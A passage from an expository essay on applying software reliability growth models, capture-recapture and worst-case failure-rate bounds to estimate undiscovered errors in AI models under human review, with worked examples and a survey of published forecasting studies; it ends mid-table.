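Now suppose an AI model has 160 visible error types, and reviewers find half of the remainder in every 1,000 hours. It also has 100 hidden types that are a hundred times harder to find. To keep things simple, developers don't retrain the model during the review, and the record contains exactly the average number of finds. Fitting a Goel–Okumoto curve at different times gives:

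| Review hours | Types found | Estimated total | Forecast remaining | Actually remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 81 | 162 | 82 | 179 |
| 2,000 | 121 | 163 | 41 | 139 |
| 4,000 | 153 | 164 | 11 | 107 |
| 8,000 | 165 | 166 | 1 | 95 |

("Remaining" here means not yet found, on the assumption that training will later remove every type on the list.)

After 2,000 hours, the forecast is 41 and the true number is 139. The forecast gets worse in relative terms as the review continues, and after 8,000 hours it is off by a factor of about 100.

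The usual checks would not reveal this. Finds are declining steadily, and the estimated total hardly moves, so it passes even a strict stability test. After 2,000 hours, the curve forecasts 21 new types in the next 1,000 hours, and on average the reviewers will find that many. Because the next finds are almost all visible errors, a curve can forecast them very well and still be very wrong about what is left.

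The hidden types contribute only one or two of the first 121 finds. Without them, the record would show 120 finds and the forecast would be 40, nearly the same. Chance alone changes the number of finds by more than that, so the record would contain almost no information about the hidden types even for a model that allows for unequal difficulty, such as Littlewood's.

The fitted total therefore estimates how many error types these reviewers would find if they kept working in the same way. It depends on both the AI model and the reviewers. If specialists could find 60 of the hidden types as easily as the visible ones, their record would give a fitted total of about 221 for the same AI model.

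Pai describes a growth model in which testing gradually reaches every place where a fault could be, and testers notice a fault there with probability K. The number of faults found therefore levels off at K times the true number. A record that levels off at 162 could come from 162 faults and testers who miss nothing, or from about 260 faults and a K of 0.62. Only outside information about K, such as an audit, can distinguish these two cases.

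Software testers have run into the same difficulty. In *Effect of Testing Techniques on Software Reliability Estimates*, Chen, Mathur and Rego found that the testing method changed the reliability estimates from one of Musa's models. Chen, Lyu and Wong (2001) argue in *Effect of Code Coverage on Software Reliability Measurement* that every technique has a limit to the faults it can reveal. Near that limit, testers find few new faults, and growth models show the software improving when the technique has only been exhausted.

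Tandem's first release may be an example. Testers found one defect in the last 1,077 hours of testing, but users later found 34. Wood writes that the defects customers found tended to involve setups that were hard to reproduce in testing, such as a very large system running continuously for months. The forecast of 33 came from a curve for defects that more of the same testing would find. Some of the 34 were probably of a different kind, so the close match between the forecast and the count was partly luck.

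Recognising hidden errors by studying the ones that eventually come to light is difficult even for ordinary code. *Will It Break in Production?* (2026) tested whether language models could distinguish faults that had escaped testing from faults that developers caught before release. One model labelled 211 of the 221 faults caught before release as having escaped testing.

### When training changes the model partway through

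Retraining partway through a record can distort the forecast, because it may also affect errors that reviewers haven't found. Take the 160 visible types again, ignoring the 100 hidden ones, and suppose that developers retrain the model after the first 1,000 hours. Training removes the 80 types that reviewers have found. What happens to the forecast depends on what else it does:

| Other effect of retraining | Finds in first 1,000 hours | Finds in second 1,000 hours | Forecast remaining | Actually remaining |
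|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Makes 40 of the unfound types undetectable | 80 | 20 | 7 | 60 |
| Adds 60 new visible types | 80 | 70 | 490 | 70 |

The forecasts use the rough formula from the start of the section. When training disguises errors, the number reviewers find drops faster, so the curve forecasts fewer remaining errors even though the model is getting worse. When training adds errors, reviewers keep finding them at a high rate, and the curve projects a very large number of remaining errors that don't exist.

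Some growth models allow for repairs that introduce faults. *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (AL-Saati, 2020) lists one in which the total number of faults grows steadily during testing. If retraining adds 5 visible error types per 1,000 review hours, for example, reviewers eventually find types at the same rate, with about 7 present at any time. But this model assumes that new faults are as easy to find as old ones. Wood thought that testers were less likely to catch defects introduced by repairs, because they tested repaired code less thoroughly than they had the first time.

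The two-stage method is also poorly suited to retraining. It works for a program that gains new code while the old code stays in place, but retraining may change every part of the model, leaving nothing for the first curve to describe.

It is safer to start a new record after each training update that could affect the errors being counted. In the case where training adds 60 types, reviewers would find 70 types in the first 1,000 hours of the new record and 35 in the next 1,000. The formula would then correctly forecast that 35 remain. Restarting doesn't help with the disguised errors. In that case, reviewers would find 20 types and then 10, so the formula would forecast 10 remaining when there are actually 50.

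After each update, someone should also check whether the error types reviewers had already found are gone. Any that remain are residual errors and belong in the total, even though the curve's estimate of undiscovered types no longer includes them.

A new record is also needed when the reviewers, instructions, tools or tasks change, because any of these can affect how quickly reviewers find errors. If only the grouping rule changes, the existing record can still be used as long as someone regroups the earlier finds under the new rule.

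Frequent restarts have a cost. If developers retrain every week, no version may get enough review for its curve to settle. They can set one version aside and keep reviewing it, although the forecast will then describe a model that users may no longer have. Or they can carry over the old rate b and estimate only the new total, from n finds in T hours:

N = n / (1 − e^(−bT)).

If reviewers find 20 types of error in the first 1,000 hours with the new version, and they still find half of the types present in that time, the total is 40 and 20 remain. But if training has halved the rate at which they find each type, they have found only 29% of the types, so the total is about 68 and 48 remain. Giving reviewers comparable sets of seeded errors before and after the update can show whether the rate has changed, provided that training affects the visibility of seeded and natural errors in the same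 way.

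## How reliability growth forecasts have turned out

Tandem's forecast for its first release was 33 defects, and people reported 34 in the first year. Studies of reliability growth models rarely compare a forecast with what happens after testing. Many check only how well a curve fits the defects used to draw it. Others forecast the later part of a test record from the earlier part and compare the forecast with the actual record. A model can do well on both tests and still be wrong about what users will run into, or about what a better reviewer would find.

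### Good fits are easy to get

*Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* is one of the largest studies of fit. It fitted nine kinds of curve to bug reports from 88 projects, covering about 384,000 defects. It scored each fit by R², which is 1 when a curve passes through every point and 0 when it does no better than a flat line at the average. The mean R² ranged from 0.90 for the worst kind of curve to 0.98 for the best.

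Those scores are less impressive than they look, because a running total of finds can only go up, and almost any rising line will follow it closely. Suppose the record follows a Goel–Okumoto curve exactly, and reviewers are now finding new errors at a quarter of the original rate. They have then found three quarters of the total, so the number still to be found is a third of the number found so far. A straight line fitted to the same record has an R² of about 0.97, yet it implies that reviewers will keep finding errors at a constant rate forever.

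The researchers acknowledge that a model can fit the data well but predict badly. They cite an earlier study of five open-source projects in which the Weibull curve, a flexible relative of the Goel–Okumoto curve, fitted the data best but predicted worst. Earlier studies also disagreed about which model fits best, even when they compared many of the same models.

### Predicting the next failure

A better test is to make repeated forecasts and compare each with the later outcome. *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions* (Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood, 1986) proposed ways of scoring such forecasts so that users could choose a model for each project instead of looking for one that is best for all projects. Abdel-Ghaly's thesis from the same year gives detailed results.

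One dataset lists the running time between 136 successive failures of a program. Abdel-Ghaly fitted ten models to the first 35 failures and used each to predict the running time until the 36th. He then added the actual time to the data, refitted the models and predicted the next, repeating this until he had 101 predictions per model.

The first score measures whether the stated probabilities match the outcomes. Say a model predicts an average wait of m = 50 hours for the next find. If waits follow the exponential distribution, as they do in the Jelinski–Moranda model, the chance of a find within t hours is

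u = 1 − e^(−t/m).

If the find comes after 20 hours, the forecaster records a u of 0.33. Over many predictions from an accurate model, the values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth of them below 0.1 and half below 0.5. If too many are low, failures are arriving sooner than the model predicts, so the model is too optimistic. A *u-plot* graphs the share of recorded values that fall below each possible value of u. The model's score is the largest gap between that graph and the line for a perfectly even spread.

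The second score, the *prequential likelihood*, multiplies together the probability densities that a model assigned to the waits that actually occurred. Dividing one model's result by another's shows how much better it predicted the whole sequence. Here are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Largest gap in u-plot | How many times less likely the best model's rival made the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
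| Littlewood | 0.08 | (best) |
| Weibull | 0.07 | 5 |
| Littlewood–Verrall | 0.14 | 33 |
| Goel–Okumoto | 0.15 | 1,300 |
| Jelinski–Moranda | 0.19 | 7,300 |

The Jelinski–Moranda gap is too large to be due to chance. Most of the error came late in the record, where 36 of the last 46 failures happened earlier than the model's median forecast. Littlewood's model, which lets faults differ in how often they cause failures, had no significant gap.

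A method can have a small gap and still forecast poorly. Abdel-Ghaly describes a deliberately poor method that predicted each wait from only the previous one or two. Its gap was 0.08, much smaller than Jelinski–Moranda's, because its errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On the second score, Jelinski–Moranda beat it by about six million to one.

A model's past success was also an unreliable guide to its future performance. After 75 failures, Littlewood–Verrall led Jelinski–Moranda by about ten to one. After 95, Jelinski–Moranda led by more than six to one, but after 115 it trailed by more than 500 to one. Someone who switched to the leading model at failure 95 would have chosen Jelinski–Moranda just before its predictions became much worse.

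Abdel-Ghaly tested models on 18 records of waiting times and 11 of failure counts, some from the same software, and found none that could be trusted on every record. The Jelinski–Moranda family did badly on most records, and Littlewood's model tended to do best among the models with a fixed number of faults. On at least one record, every model failed and Abdel-Ghaly recommended none.

### What the same record did to forecasts of the total

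These scores test forecasts of the next failure. A forecaster who wants the number of remaining errors needs something harder, and Abdel-Ghaly warns that a model which predicts one quantity well may not predict another. The thesis lists Jelinski–Moranda's estimates of the total number of faults at various points in the 136-failure record, so it is possible to compare the implied number remaining with the failures that followed:

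| Failures so far | Estimated total | Forecast remaining | Later failures in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55 | 15 | 96 |
| 60 | 77 | 17 | 76 |
| 80 | 99 | 19 | 56 |
| 90 | 100 | 10 | 46 |
| 100 | 106 | 6 | 36 |
| 120 | 133 | 13 | 16 |
| 130 | 138 | 8 | 6 |

The values in the last column are minimums, because the record ends at 136 failures and the program may have contained more faults. The forecast after 100 failures was therefore too low by a factor of at least six.

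Between the 80th and 90th failures, the estimated total rose only from 99 to 100. A manager applying Wood's rule that estimates should change by no more than 10% would have considered the forecast settled, although 46 failures were still to come. The estimate stayed slightly above the number already found and rose as more failures occurred. This would be expected if testing finds the easiest faults first and the model assumes the rest are just as easy to find.

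### Learning from past forecasting errors

If a model's mistakes are consistent, a forecaster can correct for them. Littlewood (2025), in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, recalls that he and his colleagues published such a method in 1990. They called it recalibration, and it uses the numbers from the u-plot. Let G(p) be the share of past predictions for which u was no greater than p. When the model next gives an event a probability of p, the forecaster replaces it with

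p* = G(p).

If 70% of past failures occurred by the point where the model put the chance of failure at 50%, the forecaster changes the model's next 50% forecast to 70%.

The Jelinski–Moranda predictions show how much recalibration depends on the model's errors being consistent. In the earlier part of the record, 31 of 55 failures came before the model's predicted median, so recalibrating at that stage would have changed a predicted 50% to 56%. In the later part, the true figure was 36 of 46, or 78%, so the correction would have been in the right direction but much too small. Abdel-Ghaly therefore recommends a second plot to check for a trend in the errors before correcting them.

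The same checks work on a record of people reviewing an AI model:

1. Fit several growth models to the first 35 or so error types, using hours of review as the measure of time.
2. Predict how long reviewers will take to find the next type, and save the whole probability distribution for each model, not just the average.
3. When the next type turns up, calculate u for each model, add the find to the record and refit.
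4. Compare the models on both scores, and look separately at the most recent predictions.
5. Recalibrate a model only if its errors have been similar throughout.

With the usual statistical test, a gap as large as Jelinski–Moranda's 0.19 becomes significant at the 5% level only after about 50 predictions, so a forecaster who starts predicting after 35 finds would need roughly 85 finds in total. Retraining the AI model may also change how the forecasts go wrong, so a correction learned on the old version could make forecasts for the new one worse.

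Recalibration also cannot fix an estimate of hidden errors, because it requires past outcomes, and the errors that reviewers never find produce none.

### Predicting the second half of a record

Longer forecasts have been less accurate, though the usual way of reporting them makes them look better than they are. In *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025) used 60 records of commercial and open-source software. They fitted six traditional curves to the first half of each record, chose the one that fitted best, and used it to forecast the running total of defects throughout the second half. The median error was 15.5%.

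As with capture-recapture, a percentage error in the forecast total means a larger percentage error in the number of defects still to be found. If testers find 80 defects in the first half of testing and 20 in the second, a halfway forecast that puts the total 15.5% too high predicts 35.5 new defects instead of 20, which is 78% too many.

Kim and colleagues reduced the median error to 11.9% with a neural network trained on artificial records, generated from traditional growth curves with a little noise added. Their method was clearly better than the best-fitting curve on 38 of the 60 projects and clearly worse on 21. It also beat a version of the network trained on real records from other projects. That last result is discouraging for developers who hope to supplement a short review record with histories from other AI models, although the researchers note that many public records are old,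 small or incomplete.

They also point out that these records rarely show how many defects remained undetected when data collection ended. Their study can therefore measure how well a method predicts the defects that testers or users later reported, but not how well it predicts those that everyone missed.

A good average can also hide a very inaccurate forecast. Wagner and Fischer compared five models on three US defence projects and two Siemens projects (a telecommunications product in a field trial and a web application). They fitted each model at several points and compared its forecast with the final number of failures. The Littlewood–Verrall model was very accurate overall, but only because they left out its results for one Siemens project. Its relative error there was about 6, meaning it predicted roughly seven times as many failures as occurred.

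Their own model was never the most accurate, but it was reasonably accurate on every project. They argue that this consistency is valuable because there is too little data early in a project to tell which model will fail. A forecaster who must use one model might sensibly accept slightly worse typical accuracy to avoid a sevenfold error. Reporting forecasts from several models would be safer still.

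### From test results to real use

In *Good enough reliability models*, Derek Jones argues that nobody has shown any general reliability model to be good enough. He writes that nearly all the data behind these models come from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s, and that researchers now mostly fit slight variations of old models to a few tiny data sets. A standard textbook from 1987 already discussed 18 models.

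Jones became more pessimistic after reading more of the technical literature. The follow-up post, Shape of Code's *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025), questions whether faults found in testing reveal much about the faults customers will meet. Managers want testers to find as many faults as possible for the money, and the best way to do that may be nothing like how customers ordinarily use the software. Jones sees more promise in statistical methods for populations made up of groups of very different sizes, such as undiscovered oil fields.

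Jones also told the mailing list that he had found no paper comparing the predicted time to the next fault with the actual time. Littlewood replied that he had published ways to do this about forty years earlier. He is clearly right about this, and the thesis contains many such comparisons. But Littlewood agreed that published data remain scarce, and thought the many newer models had improved accuracy only very slightly. The two positions are compatible, because a forecaster can check whether a model is working on a particular record but has no good reason to trust it before checking.

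The National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015), a chapter of a committee's report to the US military on defence systems, likewise says that growth models have "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of software in development. One reason is that reliability depends on how people use the software. Another is that developers often work until a program passes every automatic test, which leaves no failures to fit a curve to, even if the tests covered very little. AI developers who stop at a perfect score on a fixed set of checks have the same problem.

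A system may do well in developmental tests, which engineers run to find and fix problems, but badly in operational tests, where typical users try it under realistic conditions. Differences in how people use the system help explain this. Imagine a program that fails once in 1,000 hours of routine work and once in 20 hours of unusual work. If testers spend 10% of their time on unusual work, they see a failure about every 170 hours. Users who spend half their time on unusual work see one about every 39 hours. The failure rate is higher even though the program has no new faults, and a growth curve fitted to the testers' results would not predict the increase.

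The committee preferred to predict reliability from measurements of the code, such as how often programmers have changed it, how complicated it is and how many other parts it depends on. These measurements have no obvious counterpart in a trained model.

Schneidewind gives a more favourable account in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software* (1997), arguing that reliability predictions can increase trust in software such as the Space Shuttle's flight programs. But Schneidewind combined these predictions with safety criteria, risk analysis and rules for when to stop testing, so the decision to fly didn't depend on a growth curve alone.

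### Many faults, few failures

Even a perfect count of the remaining faults would poorly predict how often users meet them. In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM studied when it is worth fixing defects before customers run into them. He found that most of the benefit came from removing a fairly small number of defects that caused frequent failures and showed up early in a program's service life. Once customers had used the code for hundreds of months in total, it was usually better to wait for a problem and then correct it, partly because a fix can introduce new mistakes.

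Wagner and Fischer cite Adams's work in support of their assumption that software has many faults with low failure rates and few with high ones. Their model gives a sense of the imbalance. If each fault causes failures at 0.94 times the rate of the one ranked above it, a typical value at Siemens, the first k faults account for a share of all failures equal to

1 − 0.94^k.

The top 20 faults cause 71% of failures and the top 50 cause 95%. The model assumes infinitely many faults, so infinitely many remain after programmers remove those 50. Users then encounter failures only a twentieth as often.

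This is good news for software users and explains how a forecast of the first year's reports can be accurate even when a forecast of the total is meaningless. It is less reassuring about AI models, because the errors reviewers miss in them may be subtle rather than rare.

### Old software and new reviewers

All these studies compare forecasts with errors found by much the same kind of tester or user. For hidden errors, it matters more what someone with different abilities would find in work that earlier reviewers had finished with. The closest test of this is security flaws in long-lived software, because new people and new tools keep searching the same code.

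*Milk or Wine*, a 2006 study by Ozment and Schechter, examined 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security, over 7.5 years. To separate old flaws from new ones, they worked out when programmers had introduced the code. In the last version, 61% of the lines were *foundational*, meaning that they were older than the first version studied and had not changed since. Of the flaws reported during the study, 62% were already in the first version studied.

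The old code was open to inspection for the whole period and the new code for only part of it, so these two percentages alone don't show whether old code was safer. If programmers added code at a steady pace, the new lines were available for about half the period on average, so people reported flaws in them about twice as often per year. Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence of a decrease and concluded that OpenBSD was becoming more secure with age.

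Rescorla had earlier looked, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, for signs that years of finding and fixing flaws had improved software, and couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery. If the rate is constant, a growth curve has no decline to extrapolate. The OpenBSD study separated old code from new, which makes a decline easier to see because new code can otherwise add flaws as people remove old ones.

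The decline in OpenBSD seems to have lasted. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the analysis to 22 years, from 1998 to 2020, and added nine years of the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Both became less vulnerable over time, though today's developers didn't necessarily write more secure code. A declining curve drawn in 2005 would therefore have been right about the direction for another 15 years. This is a success for the basic idea of reliability growth, but it doesn't show that the curve would have predicted the right number of flaws.

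Measuring time in years can mislead here too, as measuring it in weeks did at Tandem. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, studied 292 reports of security flaws in Mozilla's software, 66 in the Apache web server and 21 in Tomcat, which runs web applications. If flaws were getting scarcer and harder to fix, the rate of fixes should have fallen. For Mozilla and Tomcat, Neuhaus and Plattner found that the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

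Suppose ten people fix 40 flaws in one year and five people fix 20 the next. Finds per calendar year have halved, so the rough formula predicts another 20²/(40 − 20) = 20. But each person fixed four flaws in both years, so finds per person-year have not declined and the formula gives no finite forecast. The calendar curve would look fine until somebody hired more people. Forecasts for an AI model can go wrong in the same way if the reviewers lose interest or move to another project.

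### When AI checks what people had approved

AI systems are a new kind of reviewer for old code. In 2026, OpenAI's Codex Security independently flagged vulnerable code that matched four of six security flaws later fixed in dnsmasq, a widely used network program. If those six were typical of the flaws other reviewers can find, the AI would catch about two-thirds of such flaws, though with so few cases the 95% range is 22% to 96%. The overlap suggests that the AI was finding many of the same flaws as other reviewers, but it doesn't show how many flaws only the AI could find. An old discovery curve would have left those flaws out.

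The OpenAI critic that found hundreds of errors in training data rated "flawless" is a clearer case. Human reviewers had recorded no errors in those outputs, so a curve fitted to their record would have predicted none, however long the record was. The reviewers might have caught some of the errors on a second reading, but no one could have estimated the number of errors from their verdicts.

Suppose an AI reviewer reads ten times as much per hour as human reviewers but misses the same kinds of error. A curve fitted to the errors human reviewers found can still predict how many the AI will find, once the hours are adjusted for its speed, but not if the AI also recognises errors that they couldn't.

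Developers can find out which kind of reviewer they have by saving a version of their model, or a large set of its outputs, along with the original review record. Without this archive, nobody can tell whether a newly noticed error is old, because a retrained model has no equivalent of the code history that shows when each line was written.

Suppose the original reviewers found 45 error types in the archived outputs and used their curve to forecast 5 more. A stronger reviewer later checks the same outputs without seeing the old list and reports 40 types that experts confirm, 24 on the old list and 16 new. If 5 were a sound estimate of all the types left, the chance of finding 16 or more new ones would be under one in ten thousand, even allowing for ordinary random variation around the forecast.

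The original reviewers had found 24 of the 40 types that the stronger reviewer found, or 60%. Capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 45 × 40 / 24 = 75 types, so about 30 were still undiscovered at the end of the first review, not 5. About 14 remain after both reviews. As before, this estimate will be too low if the original and stronger reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

If the stronger reviewer had found only three types that weren't on the list, the evidence would be much weaker. The original forecast might be right, or the new reviewer might share the old ones' blind spots. A reviewer that works differently, such as one that runs programs instead of reading them, is more likely to reveal a bad forecast.

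### Conditions in which forecasts held

Forecasts have been most accurate when testing changed little between the period used to fit the curve and the period being forecast. In the Siemens field trial, people used the product at a steady rate, so Wagner and Fischer could substitute calendar time for running time. When the number of people looking for flaws changes, as at Mozilla, a curve based on dates may reflect only that change.

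Test results can predict what users will meet only if the test inputs also resemble the inputs in real use. Jones accepts that a model fitted to test results can help estimate how often customers will encounter faults when the inputs are similar. When they aren't, the model can still help a manager decide whether more testing of the same kind is worth the money. Reviewers of an AI model should therefore spend some of their hours on a random sample of real tasks, even if deliberately difficult prompts reveal more errors.

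Forecast accuracy also depends on how many faults have been found. In the study of 88 open-source projects, releases with fewer than 20 reported faults didn't produce usable fits. Abdel-Ghaly's Weibull model predicted well on large records but badly on small ones. Twenty faults may be enough to fit a curve, but checking its predictions takes many more. The Jelinski–Moranda forecasts were still far too low after 100 faults.

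AI developers may find this last condition the hardest to meet, because each major training update starts a new record of errors. A team that finds five new error types a week would need 17 weeks on one version to collect 85, and reviewers will find fewer each week if the model improves quickly.

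## Bounding the failure rate that users will meet

The growth curves fitted to Tandem's first release gave estimates ranging from 2 to 362 undiscovered defects. Someone deciding whether to release a model may not need to know the total. It can be enough to know, for instance, that at most one in a thousand of the outputs users get will be wrong. Some methods can bound or extrapolate this rate without relying on a fitted total, but they all depend on someone or something recognising wrong outputs.

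The most direct way is to check a random sample of real outputs against gold labels. If n outputs all turn out to be correct, the highest failure rate q that fits this result at the 95% level solves

(1 − q)^n = 0.05,

which gives about 3/n. So 3,000 correct outputs in a row support a limit of one failure in 1,000. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, describe this method for systems that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency. At the British power station Sizewell B, testers put such a system through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail no more than once in 1,000. Failures were relatively easy to recognise there, because every simulated emergency should have shut the reactor down.

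The method assumes that testers recognise every failure. If they recognise only a fraction c of failures, the equation becomes (1 − cq)^n = 0.05 and the limit rises to about 3/(cn). After 3,000 approvals in a row, testers who recognise one failure in 20 can rule out only failure rates above 2%.

It also requires a sample with no failures, from a model that nobody changes in the meantime. Developers who keep finding errors and removing them through training need a different calculation.

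### The worst case after testing and repair

*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) sets an upper limit on the failure rate of software when programmers fix faults as they appear. A fault that often causes failures will soon be fixed, and one that almost never does will hardly bother users, so the faults that cause the most failures after testing are somewhere in between.

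Suppose an error type occurs in a fraction r of a model's outputs, and developers remove it the first time it occurs. The chance that it survives T outputs is about e^(−rT). If it survives, users will meet it at the rate r, so on average it adds this much to the later failure rate:

r × e^(−rT).

The derivative with respect to r is (1 − rT)e^(−rT), which is zero when r = 1/T. The largest possible contribution is therefore 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. If the model started with N error types, the expected failure rate can be no higher than

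N / (eT).

With 100 error types and 10,000 outputs, the limit is 0.37%. Each type contributes as follows, depending on how common it is:

| How often the error type occurs | Chance that it survives 10,000 outputs | Expected failures per million later outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 14% | 27 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 37 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 |

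The calculation does not use the failures that testers saw, and it works for any mixture of common and rare errors. However, it limits only the average outcome. If each of the 100 error types occurred once in 10,000 outputs, there would be about a 2% chance that the actual failure rate after testing was above 0.46%.

In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop tested the limit on two programs, a reactor shutdown program with 12 known faults and a European Space Agency program with 28. Bishop measured how often each fault caused failures and calculated the average failure rate that would remain after different amounts of testing. The rate stayed below the limit as long as the pattern of use didn't change. The test favored the limit, because Bishop could put the exact number of known faults into the formula.

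A forecaster has to estimate N, so some of the problems with estimating totals also apply here. They matter less, because an estimate of N that is half the true value only halves the limit. Bloomfield and Guerra, in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, estimated N from the way a company develops software. They multiplied the number of faults that each stage of work typically creates by the share that later reviews and tests miss. They report that the limit is often within a factor of 3 to 10 of the true failure rate, but warn that the answer may not be cautious even though the formula is. AI developers have no comparable records of how many error types a training run creates. They could use a capture-recapture total, but such totals are usually too low, so it would be wise to repeat the calculation with a much larger N.

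As with growth curves, the count of outputs should restart from zero after an update that may have added or altered errors. A developer who makes five such updates over 10,000 outputs has only 2,000 outputs on each version. With 100 error types in the latest version, the limit is then 1.8%, instead of the 0.37% that 10,000 outputs would give.

### When reviewers detect only some of the failures

So far, developers have removed each error type the first time it occurred. Now let c be the probability that reviewers detect the error each time it occurs. It then survives T outputs with probability e^(−crT), but users still meet every occurrence, so its contribution is

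r × e^(−crT).

This is largest when r = 1/(cT), and the limit for N error types becomes

N / (ceT).

Bishop and Bloomfield reach the same result from a slightly different assumption, that a fault causes d failures on average before programmers correct it. This gives Nd/(eT). Detecting one occurrence in 20 corresponds to d = 20.

With the same 100 error types and 10,000 outputs, the limit depends on c as follows:

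| Share of occurrences that reviewers detect | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.37% |
| 50% | 0.74% |
| 5% | 7.4% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.37% | 100% |

In the last row, the formula gives an upper limit of 100% on the failure rate, even with 10,000 reviewed outputs, so the limit is useless for hidden errors.

An average detection probability is as misleading here as in a forecast of the errors remaining. Suppose reviewers have a 50% chance of detecting each of 90 error types and a 1% chance of detecting each of another 10. The average is about 45%, which gives a limit of 0.8%. Calculating the two groups separately gives 0.7% for the first and 3.7% for the second, or 4.3% in total after rounding, with the ten hard types accounting for about 85% of the total. Auditors should therefore record which kinds of error the reviewers missed, as well as the overall miss rate, and apply the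 formula to each kind.

Solving the formula for the number of outputs shows how much review a target would take. With 100 error types, lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 37,000 reviewed outputs if reviewers detect every error, and about 736,000 if they detect 5% of errors. At ten minutes per output, reviewing 736,000 outputs would take more than 120,000 hours.

The limit depends on the product of c and T. If developers double the number of reviewed outputs but training makes the remaining errors a quarter as likely to be detected, the product halves and the limit doubles.

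### Why the failure rate falls slowly

The worst case assumes that every error type occurs at the most damaging rate, but in practice the rates vary widely. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability*, Brady, Anderson and Ball found that when a large program's faults range from very common to very rare, its failure rate after t tests is roughly k/t, where k is a constant for that program and way of testing.

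To see where this comes from, take 100 error types whose rates cover five powers of ten evenly. Twenty of them occur between once in 10 and once in 100 outputs, twenty between once in 100 and once in 1,000, and so on down to once in a million. The number of types with a rate near r is then proportional to 1/r. Adding up what each contributes after t outputs gives

∫ r × (k/r) × e^(−rt) dr ≈ k/t,

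where k is 20 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 8.7. After 10,000 outputs the failure rate is about 0.09%, roughly a quarter of the worst-case limit.

Under this law, halving the failure rate takes as much further testing as everyone has already done, but in the Jelinski–Moranda model each halving takes the same time. Adams's records of IBM software fit the slower pattern, and the rate of new finds in the Musa–Okumoto model falls in the same way. Brady and colleagues conclude that people who test a large program for 10,000 hours can expect it to run about 10,000 hours between failures at best, and usually less.

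The law also assumes that testers notice every failure and trace it to its cause. If they detect a constant share c of failures, the same sum gives k/(ct).

Brady and colleagues prove that testing removes the fewest bugs consistent with the tests the program has had to pass, a result they call a version of Murphy's law. Bugs outside the area the testers focus on remain. Suppose a program fails in 5% of uses, and a team that tests only a tenth of it reduces failures in that part to 0.01%. The team will report a failure rate of 0.01%, but customers who use all parts equally will meet failures in 4.5% of uses. This fits the researchers' experience of software development, in which a team would quickly reach diminishing returns, and then another tester would take over and soon find important bugs.

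### Correcting for a different pattern of use

Bishop and Povyakalo worked out how much to raise an upper limit on the failure rate, calculated from failure-free tests, when real use differs from those tests. For each kind of task, they divide its share of real use by its share of the tests, then multiply the limit by the largest of these ratios.

In their example, testers run 3,000 tests on five kinds of task without a failure, which gives a 95% upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. Only 6 of the tests, or 0.2%, are of the third kind. If that kind makes up 10.2% of real use, its share is 51 times what it was in testing, and the limit rises to 5.1%. The exact calculation gives 4.0%, which is 39% of 10.2%, because a system that failed at this kind of task 39% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all six tests.

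Adding 300 tests of the third kind brings the limit down to 0.22%. Adding 300 of every kind keeps it at 0.1%, as long as no kind's share of real use is more than ten percentage points higher than expected. So a team that isn't sure how people will use a model can protect itself with fairly little extra reviewing if it checks a minimum number of outputs for every kind of task, including rare ones.

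For a program that developers repair during testing, Bishop adjusts the worst-case limit according to how often each part of the code runs. The limit for the reactor program would have risen 115-fold if testers had used mostly mid-range readings and operators had then used the whole range evenly. It would have fallen slightly if the testing had been even and the use mostly mid-range. For a trained model, which has no separate blocks of code, a developer can count kinds of task instead.

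*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a method for language models that includes the operational profile. It defines reliability as the probability that a model completes the next n tasks without a failure. The method estimates the success rate on each kind of task, then averages these rates, weighting each by how often people bring that kind of task. If the weighted average is p, the chance of n successes in a row is p^n.

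In the version published in 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list GPT-4o's accuracy as 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H, two sets of reading questions. If nine tenths of the questions resemble BoolQ and the rest resemble RACE-H, the weighted accuracy is 87% and the chance of five right answers in a row is about 51%. If the proportions are reversed, the figures are 59% and 7%. The mix matters much less for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H. However, the paper is inconsistent about GPT-4o. Its table of accuracies ranks GPT-4o last of four models on RACE-H, while its discussion of another result ranks it second, so these numbers are better as an illustration than as a comparison of models.

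HIP-LLM also lets users who are unsure what to assume before seeing any data enter a range of starting assumptions. They get a range of answers, which narrows as evidence accumulates. The method shares information between related kinds of task, such as two kinds of programming, so the estimate for a kind with few results is based partly on results from related kinds.

The researchers didn't have records of real use, so they based the weights on the sizes of the test sets. They suggest that developers collect logs, count the tasks of each kind and update the weights as use changes. The method also requires each task to start in a fresh session, which excludes agents that carry information from one task to the next.

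In these experiments, answer keys and program tests decided whether an output was wrong. The researchers state plainly that their reliability figure holds only for the chosen definition of failure and way of scoring. If reviewers do the scoring, a forecaster has to correct for what they miss before weighting by use. Here is an invented example, which assumes that reviewers never reject a correct output:

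| Kind of task | Share of reviewed outputs | Share of real use | Outputs that reviewers reject | Share of wrong outputs that they detect | Outputs actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
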